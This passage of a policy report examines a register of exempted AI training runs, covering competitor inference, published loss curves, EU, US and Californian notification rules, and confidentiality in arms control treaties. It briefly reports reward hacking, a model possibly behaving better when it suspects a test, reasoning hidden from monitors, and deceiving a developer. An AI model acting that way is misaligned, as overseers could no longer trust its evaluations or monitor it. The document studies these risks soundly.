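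Competitors could also learn more by comparing entries over time. One run of 10²⁵ FLOP for a coding model would be unsurprising, but four in a year, each half as long as the last, would show that the company was adding chips or using them better, and roughly how fast. A register that keeps every past version, as trial registries do, makes such comparisons easy. Its designers would therefore need to test the published fields together, and alongside all other public information, before deciding that each was harmless.

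### What outsiders already know

How much an entry harms a developer commercially depends on how much of it competitors could have worked out anyway. For large data centres, that is a good deal. Epoch AI's staff search satellite images for rows of cooling units, backup generators and electrical substations. They count the fans on the cooling units to estimate how much power the computers draw, then infer the number of chips from the power. Air-quality permits for the generators provide a check. The Federation of American Scientists, a research organisation, sees satellite imagery as one possible way to verify future AI agreements (*Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*).

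Epoch AI's *AI data centers* listed 86 sites in September 2026. On 3 December the group estimated that its database covered 46 percent of the world's AI computing capacity (90 percent confidence interval 30 to 79 percent). Most of the sites are in the United States, and online permits are less common elsewhere. Because less is already public about Chinese sites, the same entry could reveal more about a Chinese run than an American one, and Chinese negotiators would surely notice this.

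Outsiders know less about individual runs. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) describes company-wide estimates of how five leading developers divide their computing power among research, training and serving customers. For single models, Epoch AI's 90 percent error bands extend a factor of 3 either way for confident estimates, 10 for likely ones and 31 for speculative ones. Its GPT-4 estimate is speculative, so the top of the band is nearly a thousand times the bottom. In such a case, an exact FLOP figure in a register would give a competitor substantial new information.

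A run of 10²⁴ FLOP, the limit in the MIRI draft, needs only 1,000 H100s for 29 days. By Epoch AI's figures for that chip, they would draw about 1.5 megawatts, and Epoch says it may miss sites under 100 megawatts. Under a strict moratorium, many exempted runs could be this small. Companies could fairly object that a register would expose activity that no satellite could find, while outsiders could argue that they need a register for the same reason.

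Anthropic's disclosure in December shows how wrong outside estimates of training compute can be. Its co-founder Sam McCandlish said that people generally overestimate the compute behind Claude, and that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, some much less (IT之家, *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs*, 2026). He admitted that publishing this weakened Anthropic's competitive position but thought the subject too important to keep secret.

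The figure includes reinforcement learning and other post-training, as the forum user backslashN (2026) noted in *backslashN's Shortform*. Vladimir Nesov replied that "most" allows for the possibility that the strongest models, Mythos and Fable, used more. A competitor still learns that it can build some very capable models with less compute than it thought, and that it should look for better methods before buying more chips. McCandlish revealed this without giving an exact figure for any model.

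Companies seldom disclose such information. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, an academic project that scores developers out of 100 on what they publish about their models, reported an average of 40 in 2025, down from 58 the year before, although some of the questions had changed. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. Developers were most secretive about training data, training compute, and how people use the finished models and what effects that use has. A register would cover the first two, so it would mostly collect facts that companies currently choose to withhold. Their secrecy doesn't prove that disclosure would harm them commercially. Some firms may withhold details of their training data because they fear copyright claims, and legal protection for trade secrets varies from place to place.

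### OpenAI and Anthropic publish their loss

In late 2026, two leading companies published figures that the industry had long treated as highly sensitive. During pretraining, a model gives a probability to each possible next token. The loss is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A model that always gave the right token a probability of one half would have a loss of ln 2, or 0.69. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, which is 2 in this example, and lower values are better for both measures.

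*Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), published on 22 November, reports the loss of 13 OpenAI models since GPT-3.5 on the same sample of the company's own code. One is an internal model from November that OpenAI had not released. Its loss was 0.732, compared with 0.761 for GPT-6.2 Astra, the company's best public model. Pachocki conceded that publishing the trend gave competitors a clearer picture of OpenAI's position, but he thought the need for shared safety measures outweighed that concern.

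Outsiders drew conclusions within days. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), written for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found that the loss had fallen by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by 0.156 a year since, roughly seven times faster. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz saw little difference in pretraining between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, and concluded that OpenAI's progress in that period had come almost entirely from post-training (*OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, 2026). Pretraining began to improve again with GPT-5.3. This history would help a rival decide where to put its researchers.

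A competitor could also use the curve to make a crude forecast. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities when the loss reaches about 0.68 to 0.70, according to a passage quoted in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026). If the loss keeps falling by 0.156 a year, OpenAI would get from 0.732 to 0.70 in about two and a half months and to 0.68 in four. This forecast may be wrong by a wide margin, since the recent trend rests on few models. But making it takes only a handful of numbers and no code, data or design details.

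Anthropic followed on 4 December. Kaplan said he was responding in kind and published a loss curve from Claude 1 to unreleased models. Claude 1 had a loss of 0.313 in March 2023, and Fable 5.2, the strongest public model, has 0.237. The three unreleased models, from August, September and November, have 0.238, 0.231 and 0.225. Competitors can therefore see that by August Anthropic had an internal model nearly level with Fable 5.2 on this measure. 机器之心 also reports scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests of ability. The November model scored 186.3 and Fable 5.2 scored 179.4.

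The two curves do not show which company is ahead. OpenAI and Anthropic measured loss on different text and in different units, so only the curves' shapes are comparable. They also split text into tokens differently. Suppose two models assign a passage the same probability, with a total −ln p of 120. A company that splits the passage into 150 tokens reports a loss of 0.80 per token, and one that splits it into 200 reports 0.60. Davidmanheim notes that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word, which makes its models look better per token. A common test set would fix this, but it would also give each company a far more precise view of its rivals. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, think a third party could make such a test set quite easily.

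The curves do not show any model's size, the compute behind it or the methods that improved it. The acceleration may also be partly an artefact, a possibility the philosopher Toby Ord raised about OpenAI's graph. OpenAI admits that its test sample is small. Mowshowitz doubts that the shape is an artefact but does not rule it out.

Both companies decided they could tolerate the harm from disclosure, and the second followed the first in under two weeks, which is encouraging for a register. But they chose when and how to disclose, and may have been happy for customers and investors to see the trend. Their models had also finished pretraining, whereas a register would require disclosure before or during the run, when a competitor has more time to react. A register would also apply to companies with an embarrassing curve.

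### Kaplan's objections to a limit on loss

Pachocki proposed that companies agree not to go below certain levels of loss until they can understand and monitor their models better. Kaplan values loss as a research tool but sees three problems with using it as a limit. Any exemption that set a permitted loss would have the same problems.

The first is that it takes no account of reinforcement learning. 机器之心 gives these figures, with ability scores from Anthropic's index:

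| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Ability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, which was considerably more capable. Faisal (2026) reports in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* that Kaplan concludes loss sets a lower bound on a model's abilities but no upper bound.

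Loss is also easy to manipulate. A developer could change the final stage of pretraining or add a second training objective to make the loss look worse, then recover the performance with reinforcement learning. Customers do not pay for low loss, so this would cost the company almost nothing. In an extreme example from Larsen and colleagues, a model that never outputs the letter Z could be very capable, but its perplexity would be infinite on any text containing that letter. They think auditors could catch crude tricks by reading the training code and data, although it may be unclear what counts as gaming when a company has switched to a new training objective for good reasons.

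Kaplan's last objection, about safety, is that a limit on pretraining alone would lead companies to build smaller base models and push them harder with reinforcement learning, where a badly designed reward can teach a model to cheat. Anthropic compared four models that entered post-training at about the same time, using an automated test for misaligned behaviour in which lower scores are better. The scores improved from 3.19 for the smallest, Haiku 5.5, to 2.67 for the largest, Fable 5.2. Kaplan calls this result preliminary, partly because Fable 5.2 was also the most likely to recognise a test and may have behaved better when it suspected one. OpenAI has the opposite worry, that as loss falls, models can do more without writing out their reasoning, which makes them harder to monitor. Kaplan accepts that this is a real drawback.

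He would keep loss as an early warning and add measures of the finished model's ability, tests of whether it can evade monitoring, and an estimate of how much AI is speeding up AI research. Evaluators working inside each company would check the results. Larsen and colleagues favour a loss limit more, and would support even a simple one under a reasonable third party. But they warn that companies would keep discovering better training methods while the limit held, and that these could all be used at once if the limit ended or somebody stole them. A register of runs would not record those discoveries, because a company can make them in experiments too small to need an exemption.

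## How EU, US and Californian rules treat training notifications

Of the three, only the European Union appears to require developers to tell the government about a very large training run. The United States had a similar requirement from 2023 until January 2025. California requires developers to publish safety documents but not to report individual runs. None of the three bans training, so developers who file a notice are not asking for permission. Their rules still show how governments treat such information once they have it.

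To compare the three systems, suppose an American company with European customers plans to train a language model with 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP on 100,000 H100s. At 16-bit speed and 40 percent utilisation, the run would last about 58 days. It would pass 10²⁵ FLOP on the third day and 10²⁶ halfway through.

### The European notice

The EU's AI Act sets extra duties for general-purpose models "with systemic risk", roughly those whose abilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. *Article 51*, which the European Commission publishes online, presumes that a model has such abilities once its cumulative training compute exceeds 10²⁵ FLOP.

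The company then has two weeks to notify the Commission, the EU's executive. Under the European Commission's *Article 52*, the two weeks start when the model meets the condition or when "it becomes known that it will be met". A company that has reserved 100,000 chips for two months knows well in advance that it will pass 10²⁵. Recital 112, an explanatory passage reproduced in the law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Article 52*, makes the same point about planning. The notice should therefore normally arrive before training starts. If the two weeks started only when the model met the condition, the imaginary company could wait until about day 17 of its run.

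A notification under Article 52 must include the information necessary to show that the model meets the condition, which could be little more than a compute estimate. The article does not mention the run's purpose, site or dates. The Commission's AI Office can request much more later. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, developers must keep documentation on architecture, the training process, data, computing resources and energy use, and provide it on request.

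### Runs that need no notice

Many of the runs that a moratorium might exempt would be too small to require notifying the EU. The MIRI draft treaty bans new runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, so a run of 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP would need an exemption under the treaty but would use only half the compute that triggers EU notification.

The law also covers only general-purpose models. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) give examples of models that took 10²⁴ FLOP to train but fall outside the rules because they only transcribe speech, play chess or model the weather. A model that only predicts how proteins fold would presumably fall outside them too, whatever its size. The MIRI draft includes medical technology and self-driving cars among its grounds for exemption, and both would probably involve narrow models.

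Adapting an existing model seldom requires notification either. A company that modifies another developer's model takes on a provider's duties only if it uses more than a third of the compute that went into the original. For a model trained with 10²⁵ FLOP, the threshold is about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The hospital group in the earlier example used 5 × 10²³ FLOP for its adaptation, so it would not have to notify anyone unless the original model was quite small.

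Models that stay inside the company are a harder case. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model leaves out models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market. This exclusion cannot excuse every developer from giving notice during training, because the words "will be met" would then have little effect. But a company that never means to sell a model in Europe can reasonably argue that it need not give notice. The Commission narrows this gap by treating a model as on the market if the company uses it for internal processes that are essential to a product or service for others. A model that only helps the company's own researchers might still fall outside the notice requirement.

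### Successful exceptions and the missing list

Article 52 comes close to an exemption by letting a developer argue in its notice that its model exceptionally poses no systemic risk despite passing the threshold. If the Commission accepts the argument, the extra duties end when it tells the developer. If the Commission rejects it, the duties apply from the moment the model met the threshold.

Article 52(6) requires the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk and keep it up to date, subject to the protection of trade secrets and other confidential business information. The paragraph sets no deadline and does not specify what an entry should contain.

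The Commission does not appear to have published this list by December 2026, sixteen months after the duty to notify took effect. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* confirms that the Commission has received information from developers. It has published other lists quickly. At the end of July, it named more than 180 organisations that had signed a voluntary code on labelling AI-generated content, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*. Those organisations had volunteered, however, and signing the code revealed nothing about their products.

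Even a complete list would leave out exceptions, because a model would no longer count as having systemic risk once its developer had persuaded the Commission that it was harmless. Article 52 does not require the Commission to publish the developer's argument, its own reasons for accepting it, or the number of developers that have sought an exception. An outsider who noticed that a large model was missing could not tell whether the developer had won an exception, failed to notify the Commission, or persuaded it that the model's name was a trade secret.

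The same law treats exceptions differently in its rules for high-risk AI systems, such as those that sort job applicants. A provider may decide for itself that such a system poses no significant risk, but it must then register it in an EU database. Recital 22 of *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, which amended the AI Act in July 2026, calls registration "crucial for effective market surveillance and public accountability".

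This is the nearest thing in European AI law to a public register of exemptions, though the amendment made it less useful. An entry will still list the provider, the system, its purpose and the legal condition the provider relies on. It will no longer include a summary of the provider's reasons or the countries where the system is on sale. The reasons stay in a file that national authorities can request. The main rules for these systems apply only from December 2027, so it is too early to know whether outsiders will catch unjustified exemption claims using the remaining information.

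### Who can read a European notice

Article 78 covers the notice and obliges the Commission, national authorities and everyone else who applies the Act to protect trade secrets, confidential business information and source code (Mishcon de Reya, *Article 78 Confidentiality*). The European Commission's *Recital 167* adds national security as a reason for confidentiality.

Officials can still share the information among themselves. A national authority that needs a developer's technical documentation can ask the AI Office to request it. Article 78 also allows the Commission and member states to exchange confidential information with regulators outside the EU, if they have a confidentiality agreement with those regulators and the exchange is necessary. The Commission could therefore tell US or Chinese regulators about a run without telling the public. This would be useful under a moratorium,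 but other governments have no right to the information.

A member of the public could ask for the notice under the EU's general law on access to documents, Regulation 1049/2001. The Commission must refuse if disclosure would undermine commercial interests, unless there is an overriding public interest in disclosure. A campaigner could argue that the public has such an interest in knowing that a dangerous run is under way, but a court would probably have to decide whether that argument works.

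Providers must also publish a summary of the content they used to train each model, but this comes later and covers a different subject from the notice. For text, the Commission's template only requires them to say whether they trained the model on less than 1 billion tokens, between 1 billion and 10 trillion, or more than 10 trillion. The middle band spans a factor of 10,000. *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026), from the AI Accountability Lab (AIAL) in Dublin, counted 39 summaries at the start of August and estimated that 20 models lacked one. The lab could do this because both the duty to publish and any failure to meet it are public, as they were when researchers counted missing trial results. Nobody outside the Commission can count missing notices.

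The Commission has only been able to enforce the rules since 2 August 2026. It can demand information, evaluate models, restrict their sale and fine companies up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August, with additional questions for providers of models with systemic risk. The office has also opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers. An engineer who suspects that a company never notified the Commission of a training run can therefore report it, but has no way to check beforehand whether the company did.

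Regulation 2026/1744 left Articles 51, 52 and 78 unchanged but added a duty to publish in a related area. When the AI Office finds that an AI system under its direct supervision breaks the rules, or accepts binding commitments from the company, it must publish the decision with the parties' names and any penalty. It must consider confidentiality when writing the public version, but it can't keep the whole decision secret. Article 52(6) would be stronger if it worked the same way, with the model's name always public and only the details open to objection.

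### The American reporting duty, 2023 to 2025

President Biden's Executive Order 14110, of October 2023, covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA, the threshold was 10²³, so the order would have covered some medical models trained with about a hundredth of the computation set as the EU's limit.

A company had to tell the federal government, in practice the Department of Commerce, about its current and planned training and how it protected that training from sophisticated attackers. It also had to report who owned and held the model's parameters, and the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to make a model do harm. A separate rule required reports on the location and total computing power of very large clusters.

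In September 2024 the department proposed a detailed rule that would have required companies to report each quarter whether they were carrying out a run above 10²⁶ operations or planned to do so within six months. Officials would then have sent questions, and the company would have had 30 days to answer. The imaginary 58-day run could start and finish between two quarterly reports, but the department would have heard of it beforehand because of the six-month window. The department expected no more than 15 companies to have anything to report.

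President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, and the proposed rule never took effect. The White House had announced a year earlier that it was using its legal powers to compel reports, so some companies presumably described their runs to the government during 2024. There seems to be no public list of those companies.

### Why those reports would have stayed secret

The order relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president direct industry for national defence and collect information from companies. Section 705(d) protects that information if the president considers it confidential or the company asks for confidential treatment. Officials may then publish it only if the president determines that withholding it is contrary to the interest of national defence. An official who wilfully discloses it can go to prison for up to a year.

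This clause is unusually strong because a company does not have to show that disclosure would harm it, and the government can override its wishes only on national defence grounds. A president who thought the public or a treaty partner should know about a run would have had to justify disclosure on those grounds.

The Freedom of Information Act would not have helped much. It lets anyone request federal records, but its fourth exemption covers trade secrets and confidential commercial or financial information that the government obtains from a person or company. For decades, many courts asked whether releasing the information would cause substantial competitive harm. The Supreme Court rejected that test in 2019 in *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media*, a case that began when a South Dakota newspaper asked how much each shop received in food stamps. The Court held that commercial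 information is confidential at least when its owner customarily keeps it private and the government has given an assurance of privacy.

Under that test, a company's past secrecy counts in its favour. AI companies have rarely published training compute in advance, and section 705(d) would supply the assurance. Since 2016, the Act has also required agencies to foresee some harm from disclosure before they withhold a record. A requester could challenge a refusal on this ground, but an agency could probably meet the requirement by pointing to what a rival can infer from a training run's size and timing.

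If the department had replied that it was withholding twelve pages about a named company's training plans, the requester would have learned that the company had reported something. Agencies sometimes avoid revealing this much by refusing to confirm or deny that a record exists, a practice that began with a request about a secret CIA ship in the 1970s. A purely commercial secret probably would not justify such an answer, but a large training run might well count as a security matter too. The Act does not, however, allow agencies to withhold records from Congress.

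### Federal proposals since the revocation

No federal statute appears to have replaced the reporting duty by December 2026. The voluntary accord that six companies signed in September is no substitute for a legal duty to report a run before it begins.

The administration has mostly tried to limit state disclosure rules. An executive order of December 2025 told the Commerce Department to identify burdensome state AI laws, including any that might force companies to disclose information in breach of the First Amendment, which protects free speech. It also told the Federal Communications Commission to consider a national reporting and disclosure standard that would override conflicting state laws. American courts are generally more suspicious of laws that make a company publish something than of laws that make it report the same thing to a regulator, so a public register would be more likely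 to survive a First Amendment challenge if the government wrote the entries itself from confidential reports.

Bills in Congress concentrate on testing. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, would require developers of systems trained with more than 10²⁶ operations to join a testing programme at the Department of Energy. They would have to hand over code, training data and parameters on request, and could not release a model without taking part. The department would learn a great deal about each model, but that is very different from notifying the public of a planned run.

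Anthropic has drafted its own AI safety bill, which Politico published in October 2026 and The Next Web described that month in "Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash". Under the draft, the government could block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, and outside evaluators would not need a licence. Safety advocates considered the draft weaker than the main bill already before Congress. It would also override some state laws, although Anthropic conceded that this wording was too imprecise and promised to rewrite it. If a federal law displaced California's rules without replacing their publication duties, outsiders would know less than they do now.

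### California's public documents

California's Senate Bill 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers of "frontier models", which take more than 10²⁶ operations to train, including later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. A company becomes a frontier developer when it starts a run that it intends to take past the threshold. The imaginary company would therefore qualify on the first day, but it would not have to tell anyone that the run had begun.

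The threshold may already be too high. Anthropic's December disclosure implies that most Claude models released in 2026 fall below it, although any that passed 10²⁵ FLOP would still fall under the EU's presumption.

Large developers, with annual revenue above $500 million, must publish a safety framework that explains how they decide that a model has dangerous abilities, what they do about those abilities, how they protect unreleased models from theft and how they manage the risks of internal use. They must review the framework every year and publish any material change within 30 days, with a justification. When they release a new frontier model, they must also publish a report that includes a summary of their risk assessments. The public would therefore hear officially about the imaginary model on its release date. If the developer kept the model for internal use, there would be no release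 report.

Developers may redact these documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. The published version must describe the nature of each redaction and the reason for it, as far as those concerns allow. Developers must keep the full text for five years.

This is better than the European approach in one respect, because a reader can see that something is missing and roughly why. If a developer says it removed two paragraphs on model security because they would help an attacker, a critic can at least question that claim. But the developer can make the redaction without asking the state first, and does not have to send the state an unredacted copy. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for a violation, although somebody would first have to suspect that a redaction was unjustified.

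### California's confidential reports

Under the law, a large developer must privately send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of its models. It must do so every three months or on another reasonable schedule that the developer sets. This is the closest California comes to requiring notice of an unreleased model, but the summary concerns the model's use, not its training, and need not state when the training run took place or how large it was.

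The office must restrict access to these summaries to staff who need them. It may share them with the governor, the legislature, the federal government or other state agencies after weighing the risks to trade secrets and security. The law exempts both the summaries and reports of critical safety incidents from the California Public Records Act, the state's equivalent of the Freedom of Information Act. Critical safety incidents include a model deceiving its developer in a way that substantially raises catastrophic risk.

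From 2027, the office must publish an annual report with anonymised, aggregated information about those incidents. The attorney general will publish a similar report on whistleblowers' disclosures. Neither report has to cover the quarterly summaries. Anonymity will also be hard to achieve because so few companies are large enough to report. If the office wrote that one developer had lost control of a model in March, journalists would soon try to work out which one, so the office may have to leave out most of the informative details. A register of exempted runs that published statistics instead of names would have the same problem.

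### The three systems compared

An outsider cannot reliably learn from any of these governments whether a particular run has been notified. One reason is that their confidentiality rules mostly treat the existence of a notice the same way as its contents, even though disclosing that a company has notified a run above 10²⁵ FLOP reveals far less than disclosing the architecture or the data.

Under the US Clean Air Act, a factory can claim confidentiality for its production methods but not for its emissions data, which are public even if they would otherwise be a trade secret. A treaty on AI training could likewise list a few facts about each exemption that developers may not withhold on commercial grounds.

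| | European Union | United States, 2023–25 | California |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status | In force | Order revoked; rule never final | In force |
| Trigger | General-purpose model above 10²⁵ FLOP | Above 10²⁶ operations, or 10²³ for biological models | Risk assessment of internal use of a model above 10²⁶ operations |
| Timing | Within two weeks of knowing | Quarterly, up to six months ahead, under the proposed rule | Usually every three months |
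| Contents | Evidence that the model meets the condition | Training plans, security, ownership, test results | Summary of catastrophic risk |
| Recipient | European Commission | Department of Commerce | Office of Emergency Services |
| Other readers | Foreign regulators, under confidentiality agreements | Congress, on request | Governor, legislature, federal and state agencies |
| Public record | Training-data summaries; required list of models not found | None found | Safety frameworks, release reports, yearly incident totals from 2027 |
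| Can an outsider confirm that a run was notified? | No; a published list would confirm only some models | No, unless a records request revealed it | No, because runs need no notice |

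## How arms control treaties divide information between inspectors, states and the public

European and American law mostly gives everything in a developer's notice the same protection. Arms control treaties divide information more finely, because governments that distrust each other want proof of compliance without revealing their military and industrial secrets. The treaties on chemical weapons, nuclear material, long-range missiles and biological weapons each divide it differently.

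### Chemical weapons

The Chemical Weapons Convention has been in force since 1997 and has 193 members. States must declare any old stockpiles of chemical weapons. They must also declare civilian factories that handle certain chemicals, because many ordinary industrial chemicals can be used to make weapons. Inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), in The Hague, check the declarations on site, so a company may have to let foreign inspectors into a plant that uses secret, unpatented methods.

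Under the OPCW's *Annex on the Protection of Confidential Information*, information is confidential if the state that supplied it designates it so, or if the organisation's director-general judges that disclosure could damage that state or the working of the treaty. But every member has a right to the data it needs to be sure that the others are complying, including all their initial and annual declarations and general reports on the results of verification. A country with no chemical industry can read what the United States and China have declared, but under the MIRI draft it would have no right to see their reports on training runs.

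The detailed rules are in a policy that the OPCW (2017) has revised several times. It sets three levels of sensitivity.

| Level | Harm from disclosure | Typical contents |
|---|---|---|
| Restricted | Prejudicial to the treaty, a state or a company | General reports on verification, routine correspondence |
| Protected | Substantial damage | Inspection reports, unpublished production technology |
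| Highly Protected | Serious damage | Samples, process diagrams, lists of customers and what each bought |

The marking determines how carefully people must handle a document, not who may read it. A declaration can have any of the three markings, and even a Highly Protected one goes to all member states. A state therefore can't keep its declaration from the others by choosing a stricter marking.

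A state that supplies information to the OPCW chooses the information's confidentiality level, which lasts indefinitely unless that state sets an end date. The OPCW cannot lower the level without the state's written consent. The OPCW's *Confidentiality Supplement* (2008) tells national officials to weigh the damage that disclosure could do and the advantage it could give to someone else, such as a rival company. A state seems to lose nothing by choosing too high a level, so cautious officials will probably do so often.

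The public gets very little information. Even unclassified material stays inside the OPCW and its member governments unless somebody clears it for release. Deputy Director-General Melono announced in *Opening Statement to the Twenty-Sixth Annual Meeting of the Confidentiality Commission* (2024) that staff now mark all such material "OPCW OFFICIAL". The director-general may publish facts about the organisation and general information about how the treaty is working, but normally needs a state's agreement to publish anything about that state.

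Some of the most sensitive material never reaches OPCW headquarters in The Hague. Plans, photographs and process diagrams can stay locked up at the factory, where inspectors read them during a visit. If inspectors happen to see secrets unrelated to chemical weapons, they must not record them. They may have to change their clothes or leave equipment behind, because even dust can reveal what a plant makes. A state gets at least thirty days' notice before any OPCW employee gains access to confidential information about it.

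### Two leaks at the OPCW

In March 2018 Sergei Skripal, a former Russian intelligence officer, was poisoned with a nerve agent in Salisbury. Britain asked the OPCW to identify the poison, and four laboratories analysed the samples. According to the OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Executive Council* (2018), the organisation sent its report to Britain and, at Britain's request, to all other members, and made an unclassified summary available. It withheld the laboratories' full reports even from member states, because the reports could identify the laboratories.

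Russia's foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, then announced that Moscow had received confidential findings from one of them, the Swiss laboratory at Spiez. He said the samples contained BZ, a different chemical agent that he associated with NATO countries, according to PBS's *Watchdog agency chief rejects Russian claim of 2nd nerve agent*. The laboratory's spokesman said its contract with the OPCW prevented it from confirming or denying anything, as Arms Control Law's *Novichok between opinion and fact* (2018) recounts.

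Four days after Lavrov's statement, the OPCW's director-general, Ahmet Üzümcü, explained that the laboratories had found an ingredient of BZ only in a control sample, which the OPCW had prepared to check the quality of their work. Britain's ambassador said that Russia was either hacking laboratories or making things up, and that either would violate the treaty's confidentiality (VOA). Russian agents had also tried to break into the OPCW's wifi and had spied on Spiez, according to Al-Bab's *Denying the Obvious*.

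The OPCW could correct a selective leak only by disclosing more about its methods. Inspectors under an AI treaty would have the same difficulty if a government quoted one alarming line from one of their reports on a rival's training run.

The second leak came from inside the OPCW. In May 2019 a website published an engineering assessment that disputed the organisation's account of a suspected chemical attack in Douma, Syria. The OPCW's *Report of the Investigation into Possible Breaches of Confidentiality* (2020) describes how an inspector with a minor role in the Douma work wrote it. Against instructions, he recruited university professors to help, corresponded with them from a personal Gmail account and gave them a USB drive containing Highly Protected documents and images. He also showed the assessment to at least seven colleagues who had no need to see it.

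The investigators interviewed 29 people but could not find out who had given the assessment to the website. The inspector and a former colleague, who had also disclosed Highly Protected information, both refused to cooperate. WikiLeaks published an internal email in November 2019 and five more documents that December, according to Al-Bab's *Leaked OPCW documents* (2019). In its *Note Verbal* (2020), the Permanent Mission of the Syrian Arab Republic to the OPCW questioned the organisation about its inquiry and asked it to post the questions on its public website.

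The OPCW considered the assessment a personal document based on incomplete information, while the inspectors' supporters saw them as whistleblowers. Most outsiders could not judge who was right, because they had not seen the evidence behind the official report. Inspectors might have less reason to leak if they could attach a dissent to the version of the report that all member states receive.

The penalties are fairly mild. The OPCW can censure former employees, refuse to rehire them and withhold some financial benefits. In serious cases, the director-general can waive their legal immunity so that a national court can try them. The organisation is not liable for its staff's breaches.

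A separate body, the Confidentiality Commission, exists to settle disputes over leaks. It has twenty members, four from each of five regions. It tries mediation first and, if that fails, reports on the facts and recommends next steps. Nobody called on it between 1997 and May 2016, according to the OPCW (2016). Its members were still practising on invented disputes in 2024, and the documents listed on the OPCW's *Confidentiality Commission* page include no rulings. The Salisbury and Douma affairs do not appear to have gone to it, so its lack of known cases is poor evidence that the system prevents leaks.

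### Nuclear safeguards

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that states are not diverting nuclear material to weapons. Most states have a comprehensive safeguards agreement with it, which requires them to declare all their nuclear material, report changes in their stocks and describe the design of their facilities.

The model for comprehensive nuclear safeguards agreements is INFCIRC/153, published in 1972. Its paragraph 5 requires the International Atomic Energy Agency to "take every precaution" to protect commercial and industrial secrets. The agency may give specific information about a state only to staff who need it and to its 35-member Board of Governors. It may publish summarised information about nuclear material if the Board decides to and the states concerned agree. Unlike the Chemical Weapons Convention, INFCIRC/153 gives states outside the Board no right to read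 another state's declarations.

Paragraph 8 allows especially sensitive design information to remain on the state's own premises, provided inspectors can easily examine it again. In the United States, a company that wants this treatment must apply to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, identify the document or the part concerned, and give a full statement of its reasons. The commission then weighs the company's competitive position against the country's duty to cooperate with inspectors. This process guards against excessive secrecy better than the OPCW's practice of accepting whatever confidentiality level a state chooses.

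Each year the agency reports its conclusions to the Board in a restricted Safeguards Implementation Report, and the Board authorises the release of part of it. In *IAEA6月理事会(議題5(c) 2025年保障措置実施報告(SIR))ステートメント*, the Japanese diplomat Shimizu supported releasing part of the report covering 2025.

The public sees the IAEA's conclusions but little of the reasoning behind them. The IAEA (2025) reported more than 3,000 inspections at over 1,300 facilities in 2024. It concluded that all nuclear material had remained in peaceful use in 75 states, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024*. For another 61 states, it concluded only that the declared material had remained in peaceful use. A year later, the number of states with the broader conclusion was still 75 and the agency was still evaluating 63 others, according to the EU (2026), but these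 totals do not show what is delaying a decision on any of the 63.

Far more detail becomes public when a case becomes a crisis. The IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2026) is marked "For official use only", but anyone can now read it online. The Board often releases such reports, so it was not necessarily leaked. In a later report, the IAEA (2026) describes warning Iran in January that it could not rule out diversion without declarations and access. Iran replied that military attacks had made normal inspections legally untenable.

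In July 2016 the Associated Press (AP) published leaked details of a confidential plan that Iran had given the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), showing how Iran would expand uranium enrichment from 2027. Iranian officials suspected the IAEA of the leak, but the AP said its source was a diplomat. Every government that receives a document adds people who could leak it, and investigators may never find out who did.

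### New START

New START, in force from February 2011 to February 2026, limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed nuclear warheads each, on no more than 700 deployed missiles and bombers. Twice a year, each country gave the other a database of its missiles, launchers and bombers, with the numbers of each type at each base. Every missile and bomber had its own identifying number, and each side notified the other when it moved one or changed its status. The two countries had exchanged more than 25,000 such notifications by early 2023. Each could also inspect the other up to 18 times a year.

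Article VII of the treaty set out what the two countries could publish. Either could release the overall totals for both sides and data about its own forces. Neither could publish coordinates, identifying numbers or site diagrams unless both agreed. Both also had to agree before either could release other details about the other's forces.

The public totals showed that in September 2022 Russia had 1,549 deployed warheads, one below the limit, on 540 missiles and bombers. The public could compare those figures with the treaty's limits without learning where any missile was. Under an earlier treaty, START, researchers could also see a breakdown of Russian forces by missile type and base.

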